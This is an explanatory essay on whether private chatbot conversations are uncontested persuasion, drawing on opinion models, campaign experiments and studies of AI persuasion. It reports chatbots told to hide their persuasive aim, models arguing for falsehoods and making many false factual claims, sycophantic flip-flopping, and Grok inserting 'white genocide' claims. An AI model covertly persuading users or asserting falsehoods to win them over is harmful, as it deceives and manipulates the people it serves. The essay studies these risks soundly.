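# Is a private conversation with an AI chatbot an uncontested channel of persuasion?

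## How opposing messages cancel out, and what it means for a conversation to lack them

Political persuasion has mostly been public. Parties buy advertisements, post leaflets and send volunteers to doorsteps, and their rivals target the same voters in the same ways. AI chatbots have added a private form. As Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and these conversations can shift their views.

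Only the user and the chatbot take part in a private conversation, so some people conclude that it is an uncontested channel, meaning one without counter-messages. A counter-message is any message that argues against a persuader's message, whether it comes before, during or after it. Persuasion in mass politics usually achieves little. If this is because rival messages cancel each other out, a persuader without a rival should do much better, but if the cause lies elsewhere, the lack of a rival may hardly matter.

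### Zaller's account of opposing messages

American research from the 1940s onwards suggested that election campaigns have "minimal effects" on how people vote. Critics objected that this net effect could mislead, because each side responds to the other's advertising and two real effects may cancel out.

Political scientist John Zaller explained how this could happen inside people's heads in his book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. His model is called Receive-Accept-Sample, after its three steps. Its basic unit is the "consideration", which the chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* (1992) defines as any reason that might lead a person to decide a political issue one way or the other.

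People first have to receive a message, and those who follow an issue closely receive more of them. They then accept or resist it. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, people tend to resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Finally, when asked for an opinion, they average the considerations that come to mind at that moment rather than recalling a stored answer, and recent considerations come to mind more easily. As a result, people who pay a moderate amount of attention are often the easiest to persuade, because they hear more than the inattentive and resist less than the well informed.

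A hypothetical voter has eight reasons in mind about a proposed tax, four for it and four against. If each reason for the tax counts as 100 and each reason against it counts as 0, the voter's opinion is the average, 50. The tax's supporters then run a campaign, and the voter accepts two new reasons for it. Six of the ten reasons now favour the tax, so the opinion rises to 60. Next, the opponents run an equally strong campaign, and the voter accepts two new reasons against it. Six of the twelve reasons now favour the tax, so the opinion returns to 50. Polls taken before and after the two campaigns would show no change, even though each campaign shifted the voter's opinion.

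With one new reason against instead of two, the voter would end at about 55. In *Two-sided information flows*, Zaller (1992) thought this kind of partial cancelling was typical, with a weaker message partly offsetting a dominant one. His example is the Iran–Contra scandal of the 1980s. The news was heavily against President Reagan, but some Republican senators defended him and may have kept his approval ratings from falling further.

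A population average can hide more than a single voter's answer can. Suppose half the voters lean left and start with six reasons out of eight in favour of the tax, which puts them at 75. The other half lean right and start with two out of eight, which puts them at 25. Each campaign sends every voter two reasons, and voters accept only the reasons that suit their side. The left half rises to 80, the right half falls to 20, and the population average stays at 50.

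Without the opponents, the left half still climbs to 80, but the right half stays at 25, because these voters resist the supporters' arguments on their own. The average is 52.5. Removing the opposing campaign moved the average by only 2.5 points, compared with the ten points that the first voter moved. Whether the listener resists matters at least as much as whether an opponent is present.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes one consideration. For example, a rally by an extremist group can be presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. They had adults and students read frames about such a rally and about a plan to manage urban growth. Some participants read one side and others read both, and the frames differed in strength and in how often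 they appeared. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out, leaving opinion near that of people who had read neither. But a strong frame generally influenced opinion more than a weak one, even when the weak one appeared more often.

Opposing messages cancel out only if they are similarly strong and the person takes in both. Chong and Druckman's participants also saw both sides in one sitting, so they had less chance to forget the first argument than if the reply had come days later.

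In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still regards the core of his model as sound, but thinks his earlier book exaggerated how much of public opinion political leaders can shape. Leaders have often found it hard to shift racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. He also takes seriously Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. A shift in a survey answer may therefore be real and still have little consequence.

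### What 49 campaign experiments found

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017; published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2018) is the best test of how far real campaigns move voters. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 earlier field experiments and added nine studies of their own. The experiments covered post, phone calls, doorstep visits, and some television and online advertising. Real campaigns chose the voters and wrote the messages.

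The effects below are in percentage points of vote share, or the nearest measure available. Each interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. All five rows come from the pooled earlier studies.

| Type of contest and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
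| General election, earlier contact, measured again later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is that campaign contact close to a general election persuaded about one voter in 800, which they treat as zero. Campaigns did better in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, and in ballot measures, where voters decide a policy directly. The estimate for primaries is less certain than the one for ballot measures because its confidence interval includes zero.

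Timing made a large difference in general elections. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, doorstep visits in late August raised support for the Democratic candidate by about 6 points, but the effect was gone when Kalla and Broockman checked the same voters again near election day. The same canvassing programme had no detectable effect when it ran closer to the vote. In an earlier experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues, television advertisements for Rick Perry, then running for governor of Texas, produced an immediate gain of about 5 points that vanished within a week.

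Kalla and Broockman argue that the zero effect is not a case of Zaller's two campaigns cancelling out, and their reason also matters for chatbots. The experiments randomly assigned individual voters to receive the message, and an opposing campaign did not know who they were, so it could not direct its response only at them.

In the invented tax example, a canvasser gives one voter two new reasons in favour, which moves that voter from 50 to 60, while a similar voter who had no visit stays at 50. Opposing advertisements then give both voters two reasons against, and the first drops to 50 and the second to 40. The visited voter is back at the starting point, but the gap between the two is still ten points. That gap is the persuasive effect, the difference between people who received the persuasion and comparable people who did not. Opposing advertising that reaches everyone can hide the effect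 from a pollster without removing it. Kalla and Broockman measured this gap, and close to general elections they found none.

Opposing messages still play a part in their explanation, but a less direct one. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard both sides' arguments in the news and remembered what they care to, so a canvasser mostly repeats what they know. Most of them then decide by party label. Persuasion did work in the primaries and ballot measures in the analysis, nearly all of which were also competitive. This suggests that competition without party labels does not eliminate persuasion.

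Cancellation is therefore only one candidate among several for the smallness of campaign effects:

- Inattention: many people never take in the message, because they ignore political news or throw the leaflet away. This cannot explain the doorstep results, since a canvasser had spoken to the voters in person.
- Forgetting: the loss of the Perry effect within a week looks more like fading memory than like a well-aimed reply, although the experiment cannot separate the two.
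- Fixed loyalties: party attachment fits the contrast between general elections and ballot measures better than anything else here.

Errors in measuring people's exposure and opinions may also make the news media's effects seem weaker than they are. When Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, corrected for such errors in data from the 1980 presidential campaign, he found several strong effects, especially for network television news. This problem is smaller in experiments where the researchers know who received the message.

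These explanations have different implications for a private chatbot. If messages fail mainly because of people's loyalties, they will still face that obstacle when no one is arguing the other side. If they fail mainly because people pay little attention, a chatbot may be much more persuasive, but mainly because the user is reading closely and replying rather than because opposing messages are absent.

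### Three meanings of "uncontested"

The worry about chatbots comes from both their skill at persuasion and the control companies have over them. Hackenburg and colleagues describe elections, lobbying and fundraising as contests between rival persuaders, and warn that the side with access to the most capable AI could win them, rather than the side with the better case or the more talented advocate. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use this episode to illustrate a widespread fear that the companies behind chatbots could steer what millions of users believe.

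Privacy strengthens the argument. Rivals can watch a television advertisement, check its claims and answer it before the same audience. They cannot see a private chat, so they do not know which arguments the chatbot made, or even that it made any, and the user may never look for the other side. The chatbot can also fit its case to one person's doubts and answer each objection as it comes. If mass persuasion is weak because opposing messages cancel out, then a chatbot's messages should have their full effect, because they run unopposed in millions of conversations at once.

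That argument contains three separate claims:

1. No opponent speaks during the conversation.
2. Opponents cannot see what the chatbot said, and so cannot answer it.
3. No opposing message reaches the user before the belief matters, for example before the user votes, buys something or accepts a medical treatment.

Doorstep canvassing shows how much the first claim differs from the last, which people easily infer from it. The canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's own studies asked voters which issue was most urgent to them and then argued from that issue. No rival canvasser was present, and the vast majority of the voters had no other persuasive visit at the door. The conversations were about as free of opponents as two-person conversations can be, yet they moved hardly anyone in the last two months before a general election. Poor canvassing was not the reason, because the same organisation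 had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary.

The comparison is limited because a chatbot can supply far more information than a canvasser, and most chatbot experiments concern policies, on which opinions change more easily than votes for a party's candidate. Even so, the doorstep results show that persuasion does not always become powerful when no opponent is present.

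An argument made in a private conversation can still be contested afterwards, because opponents can answer it without knowing that a chatbot made it. Someone whom a chatbot has turned against a new tax may see the case for the tax on the evening news, because the tax is a current issue. Such a reply will be less exact than one aimed at the chatbot's own words, and may leave its strongest point unanswered. A public message can also go uncontested, as when no one bothers to answer an advertisement about an obscure local planning rule.

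None of the three claims settles whether the change lasts. A belief can fade without any rebuttal, as the Perry advertisements suggest, or persist despite one.

### A formula for the average shift

These pieces fit into one expression for how far private conversations move the average opinion of a population by the time the belief matters:

**average shift = q × (s × r − k × c)**

Here q is the share of the population who have the persuasive conversation, and s is the immediate shift among them, in points on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. The share of that shift that would remain without any rebuttal is r, which accounts for ordinary forgetting. Of the people who had the conversation, k is the share who later meet a rebuttal, and c is the number of points by which the rebuttal reduces the remaining effect. As the tax example showed, c has to measure how much the gap narrows between these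 people and comparable people who never had the conversation, so an advertisement that lowers agreement equally in both groups does not count.

Take some invented values. Two people in a hundred have the conversation (q = 0.02), and it moves them 10 points on average (s = 10). Without a rebuttal, 40 per cent of the shift would remain (r = 0.4). Half of them later meet a rebuttal (k = 0.5), which takes away 4 points (c = 4). Then:

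0.02 × (10 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 4) = 0.02 × (4 − 2) = 0.04 points.

A conversation that moved each participant by 10 points has moved the population by 0.04 points. Most of the loss comes from q, the share of the population that had the conversation. If nobody met a rebuttal afterwards (k = 0), the effect would only double, to 0.08 points. If a fifth of the population had the conversation instead of a fiftieth, the effect would rise tenfold, to 0.4 points. On these numbers, how many people have such conversations is a bigger concern than who answers them. The priorities would be different with k = 1, because rebuttals would then wipe out the whole effect.

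The formula is crude. It treats each person as having one conversation and leaves out what users pass on to their friends. It also requires a value of s for the people who would really have the conversation, who may be easier or harder to persuade than paid volunteers. And it assumes that all the chatbots argue for the same side. If one company's chatbot argued for a tax and another's argued against it, to equal numbers of users and with equal success, average opinion would not change, even though no user had heard both sides. Opposing messages can therefore cancel out across private conversations, as well as within one person's mind as in Zaller's model.

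Researchers know much more about s than about q. Nearly all the evidence on chatbots comes from survey experiments, which randomly assign paid participants to a message or conversation and then ask them about their views. Velez and colleagues observe that such studies measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation is taking place. This amounts to setting q to 1 in the formula.

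## Who argues the other side inside a private chat

No rival persuader takes part in a private conversation, but arguments against the chatbot's position can still come up. Users may raise objections themselves, or know something that contradicts what they read. The chatbot may also present both sides, or give up a position it cannot defend.

### Users who argue back

Counterarguing means raising one's own objections to a message, aloud or silently. In Zaller's model, an objection counts as one more reason against, so it can protect a user's opinion even if it doesn't change what the chatbot says. If a chatbot gives the voter in the tax example two new reasons for the tax and the voter thinks of two against it, the voter's opinion ends where it began, without an opposing campaign having to supply those objections.

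People may argue the other side less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against each participant's initial view. The researchers varied only whether they told participants that they were chatting with an AI or a person.

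People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They disagreed less openly, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of doing so with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance.

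If this explanation is right, the difference should shrink when arguing with an AI seems worthwhile, and Tomaino reports that it did. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage diminished, when the researchers told them that the AI was open to persuasion or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they could not answer. This suggests that the AI label did not simply make the arguments look better, because it would then have helped those messages too.

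Tomaino gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and most people have little at stake in the timing of their exercise. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) got a different result when they passed a chatbot off as a person. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, they found that a chatbot arguing against conspiracy theories worked about equally well whether participants thought it was an AI or a human.

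In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They expected the chatbot to be more persuasive when it was labelled as an AI, but it was less persuasive. Compared with a control group, participants who knew they were debating an AI lost about 8 points of confidence in their theory, while those who thought the same chatbot was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lost about 14.

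The two groups did not clearly differ in counterarguing (p = 0.06). Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and Ballot and colleagues estimate that this could explain 3.9 points of the difference between the labels. The estimate is uncertain because people the chatbot persuaded may have judged it more favorably afterwards. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. These people may have been harder to persuade, although they resembled the others in age, education and initial belief.

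In a debate experiment with GPT-4, by contrast, participants who believed their opponent was an AI were more likely to shift their opinions, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. However, the participants were guessing, and someone who finds an opponent's arguments unusually good may conclude that the opponent is an AI.

The topic may explain part of the disagreement. A person chatting about exercise may not bother to argue with a machine, while a person discussing vaccines may care more about whether the source is neutral. Ballot and colleagues also suspect that people have become warier of chatbots over time. Whatever the explanation, people are not consistently less guarded with an AI.

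Knowing what the AI is trying to do has a clearer effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot argued for a set position, under instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. They presented the chat to all participants as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy.

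One group received no further information. A second saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, saying that the content was AI-generated. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
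| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no detectable difference, probably because at least 98 per cent of each group already knew they were talking to an AI. For the same reason, the experiment does not contradict Tomaino's, in which participants held different beliefs about their partner.

Showing people the instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). These participants also reported more counterarguing, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, but they were not clearly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without any disclosure.

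Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot show that the extra counterarguing caused the smaller shift, because they asked about it only after participants had given their final opinion. They also measured each shift by comparing opinions before and after the chat, without a group that had no persuasive chat, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the size of each shift. They chose issues on which an earlier chatbot had been fairly persuasive. People who had read the chatbot's instructions in advance still moved about 6 points in its direction, though less than people who had not.

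Users who do argue back are also up against a chatbot that replies quickly and does not tire. Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached human experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. A typical user has had no coaching and cannot answer every claim in a long reply.

Users who push back harder may just get more arguments from the chatbot. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a language model's advice on a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. An objection can therefore remind users why they hold their view, but also prompt the chatbot to give them new reasons to abandon it.

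### What the user already knows

Good objections require some knowledge of the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such knowledge protects people from false claims. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

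The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. On which day is it half as big as on day 10? The correct answer is day 9, but the model sometimes had to argue for day 5.

Jones and colleagues combined data from their four experiments, using only conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its earlier accuracy could not reveal whether it was now right. The table gives their estimates of how often participants ended up choosing the AI's answer.

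| Participant's first answer | Participant 50% confident | Participant 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right, so the AI argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, so the AI argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |

Falsehoods persuaded unsure participants about as well as the truth did. Among confident participants, the truth had an advantage of about 17 points, almost entirely because people who were confidently right were harder to persuade. Their knowledge offered only weak opposition to the chatbot, since even people who were right and 90 per cent confident gave way in an estimated 60 per cent of conversations.

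Confidence was not a reliable sign of knowledge either. Participants were at least 90 per cent confident in only about a fifth of their answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that many people get wrong, so confidence is probably a better guide in everyday matters. Self-described experts in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but participants more inclined to think hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

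Many participants kept whatever doubts they had to themselves. The adviser contradicted their first answer in about three out of five conversations, but they openly disagreed in 31 per cent of all conversations. Half of the participants did ask probing questions.

Discussion can help or harm someone who knows the right answer. In one experiment, each participant's final conversation was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent. The AI argued for the wrong answer and persuaded them in 42 per cent of cases. When it stated the wrong answer without discussion, it succeeded in 17 per cent.

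Yet true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when there was a discussion. In the earlier rounds of the same experiment, among participants who received no feedback, the AI succeeded in 81 per cent of discussions when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. Statements made without discussion did no better when they were true. People can notice flaws in an argument while discussing it, though the chatbot can also use the discussion to explain those flaws away.

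Noticing a falsehood did not make people warier of the adviser. In another experiment without feedback, the final round used questions on which participants were unsure. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89 per cent of participants in that round, compared with 90 per cent for an AI that had been right four times.

The results changed when the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. In the experiment with confidently correct participants, an AI with a record of errors then succeeded in only 21 per cent of final conversations, against 67 per cent for one with a record of being right. People learned to distrust a bad adviser because feedback from outside the chat contradicted it. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback often comes late in real life, and that on many political questions it never comes.

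One of the four experiments compared a language model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The human advisers succeeded in 65 per cent of final conversations when they argued for the truth and 33 per cent when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded in 78 and 63 per cent. Success rates were therefore higher for the truth by 32 points with humans and 15 points with GPT-5, but the difference between those two gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

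If the gap is real, the human persuaders' own knowledge may be part of the reason. They did worst when arguing for a false answer they had themselves rejected, succeeding only 26 per cent of the time. People may find it mentally or socially hard to argue well for something they think is false. In a conversation between two people, the persuader's doubts can help the other side even when nobody argues for it.

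The comparison provides another test of whether it matters that people think they are talking to an AI. About half the participants with a human adviser thought the adviser was an AI, and the advisers persuaded them about as often as they persuaded the rest.

Most participants in these experiments were psychology students, and none earned extra money for correct answers. Jones and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to politics and ethics, where people's views may be part of their identity. Policy disputes also have no agreed correct answer. Familiarity with the other side's arguments protects users in these disputes, as it did the voters in Kalla and Broockman's studies, who had heard both sides by the last weeks of a campaign. On an obscure issue, a user may not know any of those arguments.

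### The chatbot as a source of the other side

A chatbot can also supply the other side's arguments. The same language model can set out the case for and against a tax, or argue only one side, depending on its instructions.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants talked to a chatbot about a social issue and then discussed the issue with another person. One version of the chatbot presented both sides, another opposed whatever the participant said, and a third supported it. Of the participants with the opposing chatbot, 59 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 33 per cent with the supportive one and 31 per cent with the balanced one.

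These shares are rough, because with about 28 people in each group, one person counts for almost 4 percentage points. The later discussion may also have contributed to the changes. A larger study supports the result for opposing chatbots. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 participants in total. Chatbots argued against each participant's most polarised political view, and participants' views on those issues became less polarised.

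An opposing chatbot challenges the opinion a user brings to the conversation. But if a company or campaign has chosen the chatbot's position, the chatbot is a persuader and nobody presents the case against it. In Song and colleagues' experiment, only the balanced chatbot reliably gave users both sides. The opposing version tended to lower participants' trust in the chatbot, which gives developers who want satisfied users a reason to avoid it.

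Some chatbots give in when a user insists on something false. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven language models in which the same false statement came up repeatedly within a conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of replies affirmed the statement, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. The model that the Boston consultants used had the opposite fault, since it defended its own answer more strongly under pressure. Neither behaviour gives users a dependable account of the other side.

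Even with no human opponent present, the counter-message can also come from the persuader, when a model abandons a position it was told to defend. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI openly gave up its position in 8 per cent of the conversations where it had to argue for a falsehood. When it had to argue for the truth, it did so only once in 1,467 conversations. It gave in more often when the participant had disagreed from the start (11 per cent) than when the participant had agreed (2.6 per cent). In 14 conversations, the AI corrected a participant who already shared the answer it was supposed to defend.

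These reversals usually ended the attempt at persuasion. When the AI and the participant disagreed, the AI succeeded in 71 per cent of conversations where it kept to its position and 8 per cent of those where it gave in.

However, almost half of the reversals were on the sourdough question, where simple arithmetic shows that the false answer is wrong. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no reversals. A one-sided case for a tax seldom contains such an obvious contradiction, so a model would have less reason to abandon it.

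This protection may also be disappearing as models improve. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5. The fourth used GPT-5, which did not reverse its position once in 702 conversations. The researchers had by then removed the questions that caused the most reversals, but on the remaining ones GPT-4.5 had still reversed its position 4.6 per cent of the time when arguing for a falsehood. Jones and colleagues think GPT-5 probably follows its instructions more strictly.

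A strictly obedient model helps whoever instructs it. Users benefit when they ask it for the best arguments against its last answer. But companies and campaigns that offer a chatbot can give it standing instructions before the conversation starts, and users normally do not see them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, and the instructions in Jones and colleagues' experiments expressly allowed false information. If a company's or campaign's instructions conflict with a user's request for both sides, a more obedient model may give the user a weak version of the opposing case.

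Users would have trouble recognising this. Grok's remarks about South Africa stood out because they turned up in conversations about baseball. A one-sided answer to a question about tax would look much like any other answer. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants whose adviser had been wrong in every earlier round noticed that it was often wrong. But when asked why, they rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and deliberate instructions to mislead them (5.9) almost equally as explanations.

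The law does little to help users learn a chatbot's purpose or instructions. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, which almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew. A separate EU regulation makes political advertisers identify their advertisements and name the sponsor, but it does not cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending the same principle to a chatbot's purpose and instructions. Because an operator could misreport these, they argue that the disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

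## How far one conversation moves people, and whether the missing opponent explains it

Users voice only some of their objections and chatbots seldom back down, so a persuasive conversation should move people. How far it moves them is s in the formula for the average shift. Two large studies from 2025 measured this for political opinions, and most of the effects they found were much larger than those of ordinary campaign material. An obvious explanation is that no opponent was there to answer the chatbot. Several experiments are relevant to that explanation, but none tests it directly.

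### Opinions on British policy issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 UK adults, run before the comparison with human experts. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models. In the persuasion groups, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two turns without losing pay, but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

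The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. Participants who had disagreed with that position at the start moved 15.2 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points overall, and 26.1 points among those who disagreed. Part of the observed shift was still measurable a month later.

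Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The message moved them 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved people a further 2.9 and 3.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52 per cent more for GPT-4.5, though 2.9 points on top of 6.1 is closer to 48 per cent. Either way, the message, which readers could not question, had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

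The missing opponent cannot explain the remaining third, because nobody argued against the written message either. The added effect of conversation must come from something else, such as the chatbot's replies to the user's doubts or the greater amount of material.

The researchers' evidence suggests that the material the models present explains their persuasiveness. They randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Campaigners think highly of moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, but both did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the case to the individual added less than half a point.

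Models also persuaded more when they made more checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in effects between the experimental conditions. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than ten under the other instructions. However, the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. Conversations with more claims are probably also longer and sound more expert, so the claims themselves may not have caused the extra persuasion.

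Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate overall, but the most persuasive combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were wrong. That is almost seven false claims per conversation, with nobody else present to correct them. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, since a model explicitly told to make things up made more of them without becoming more persuasive. Even so, an opponent would attack them first, which gives some reason to think that an opponent would have made a difference, although a human would struggle to check 22 claims in nine minutes.

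### Voters choosing between candidates

Political candidates are a harder test than policies, because most voters already have a favourite. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had voters in three countries talk to a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two leading candidates. They ran a similar experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

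The table shows how far apart the two groups of participants ended up on a scale from 0 to 100, where each end means complete support for one side.

| Contest | Gap between the two groups, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 (Harris or Trump) | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 (Carney or Poilievre) | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 (Trzaskowski or Nawrocki) | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
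| Massachusetts ballot measure, voters without extreme views | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

These gaps are between users of chatbots that argued for opposite sides, so they are not directly comparable with the 9.4 points in the British study, which compared persuasion with no persuasion. If one chatbot moves its users from 50 to 55 and its rival moves other users from 50 to 45, the gap is ten points, but each conversation has moved people only five. Assuming the rival chatbots were about equally persuasive, one conversation moved voters by roughly 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland.

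Voting intentions also shifted. In Canada, the share of participants who said they would vote for Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher among those who had talked to Carney's chatbot than among those who had talked to Poilievre's. The corresponding gap for Harris was 3.1 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, that the chatbots did better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at mobilising supporters.

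The researchers suggest that the US effect was small because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so more facts made less difference. They give this explanation in their replies to referees, which the journal published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. Kalla and Broockman gave the same explanation for why late campaigning failed in general elections.

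One referee suspected that the design of the experiments was partly responsible, and also asked about polarisation and two-party politics. Half of the American conversations, for example, were about the candidates' personalities, while the Canadian and Polish ones were about policy. But Lin and colleagues' regression estimates imply a US gap of only about 3.8 points for policy conversations and 2 points for those about personality. Detailed instructions on how to persuade did not matter much either. Removing them in Poland shrank the gap by 1.8 points, which could be chance.

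Americans aren't generally hard to persuade either, as the Massachusetts result shows. The 22.7 points come from 193 voters who had room to move in both directions, which makes the chatbots look more persuasive. But the chatbot also moved strong opponents of the measure 14.8 points toward support, compared with a control group, and strong supporters 5.6 points toward opposition. Kalla and Broockman's campaign experiments showed the same contrast between ballot measures and general elections.

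In the US experiment, participants' initial preferences and their experimental group together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in their final preferences, compared with 79 per cent in Canada and Poland. Fixed loyalties could therefore explain the small US effect as well as familiarity with the candidates does. The two explanations are hard to separate because most people have already taken sides in a race between famous candidates.

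Voters in all four contests talked to the chatbot with no opponent present, yet the largest gap was almost eight times the smallest, so something other than the opponent's absence must explain the difference. If familiarity is the reason, American voters had already heard the opposing messages before the experiment began, and only the conversations themselves were uncontested.

Experts disagree about whether such experiments exaggerate the effects. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for studies with AI may be easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot. But Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, thinks the figures are probably too low, because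 people encounter these systems repeatedly in everyday life.

### Advertisements without a reply

Doorstep canvassing showed that a message can fail even when nobody answers it, and survey experiments on political advertising lead to the same conclusion. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 such experiments. Participants watched an advertisement and then gave their opinion of the candidates before any rival campaign could respond.

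The average effects were small, and similarly so among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in both closely fought and safe states. So the low average is not the result of large movements in opposite directions offsetting each other, as it was for the left-leaning and right-leaning voters in the tax example.

Vargiu and Nai rely on this research when they describe the American chatbot effect as larger than that of the average advertisement. They consider it realistic that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The fair comparison is with the effect of one conversation in the race between Harris and Trump, about 1.4 points, because both figures concern well-known presidential candidates. The chatbot's lead is then modest. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* also describes its effects as not much larger than those of traditional advertisements,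 particularly in the United States.

These experiments found little effect for an answer to remove, so they do not rule out that an answer would have made a difference. Starting with a conversation that persuades well and removing parts of it can show more clearly what makes it persuasive.

### Taking a debunking conversation apart

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this with conversations about conspiracy theories. The researchers asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain what had convinced them. A language model turned each answer into a single statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. The analysis included only people whose first rating was at least 50, and their average was about 81. A chatbot then argued against the theory, and participants rated the statement again.

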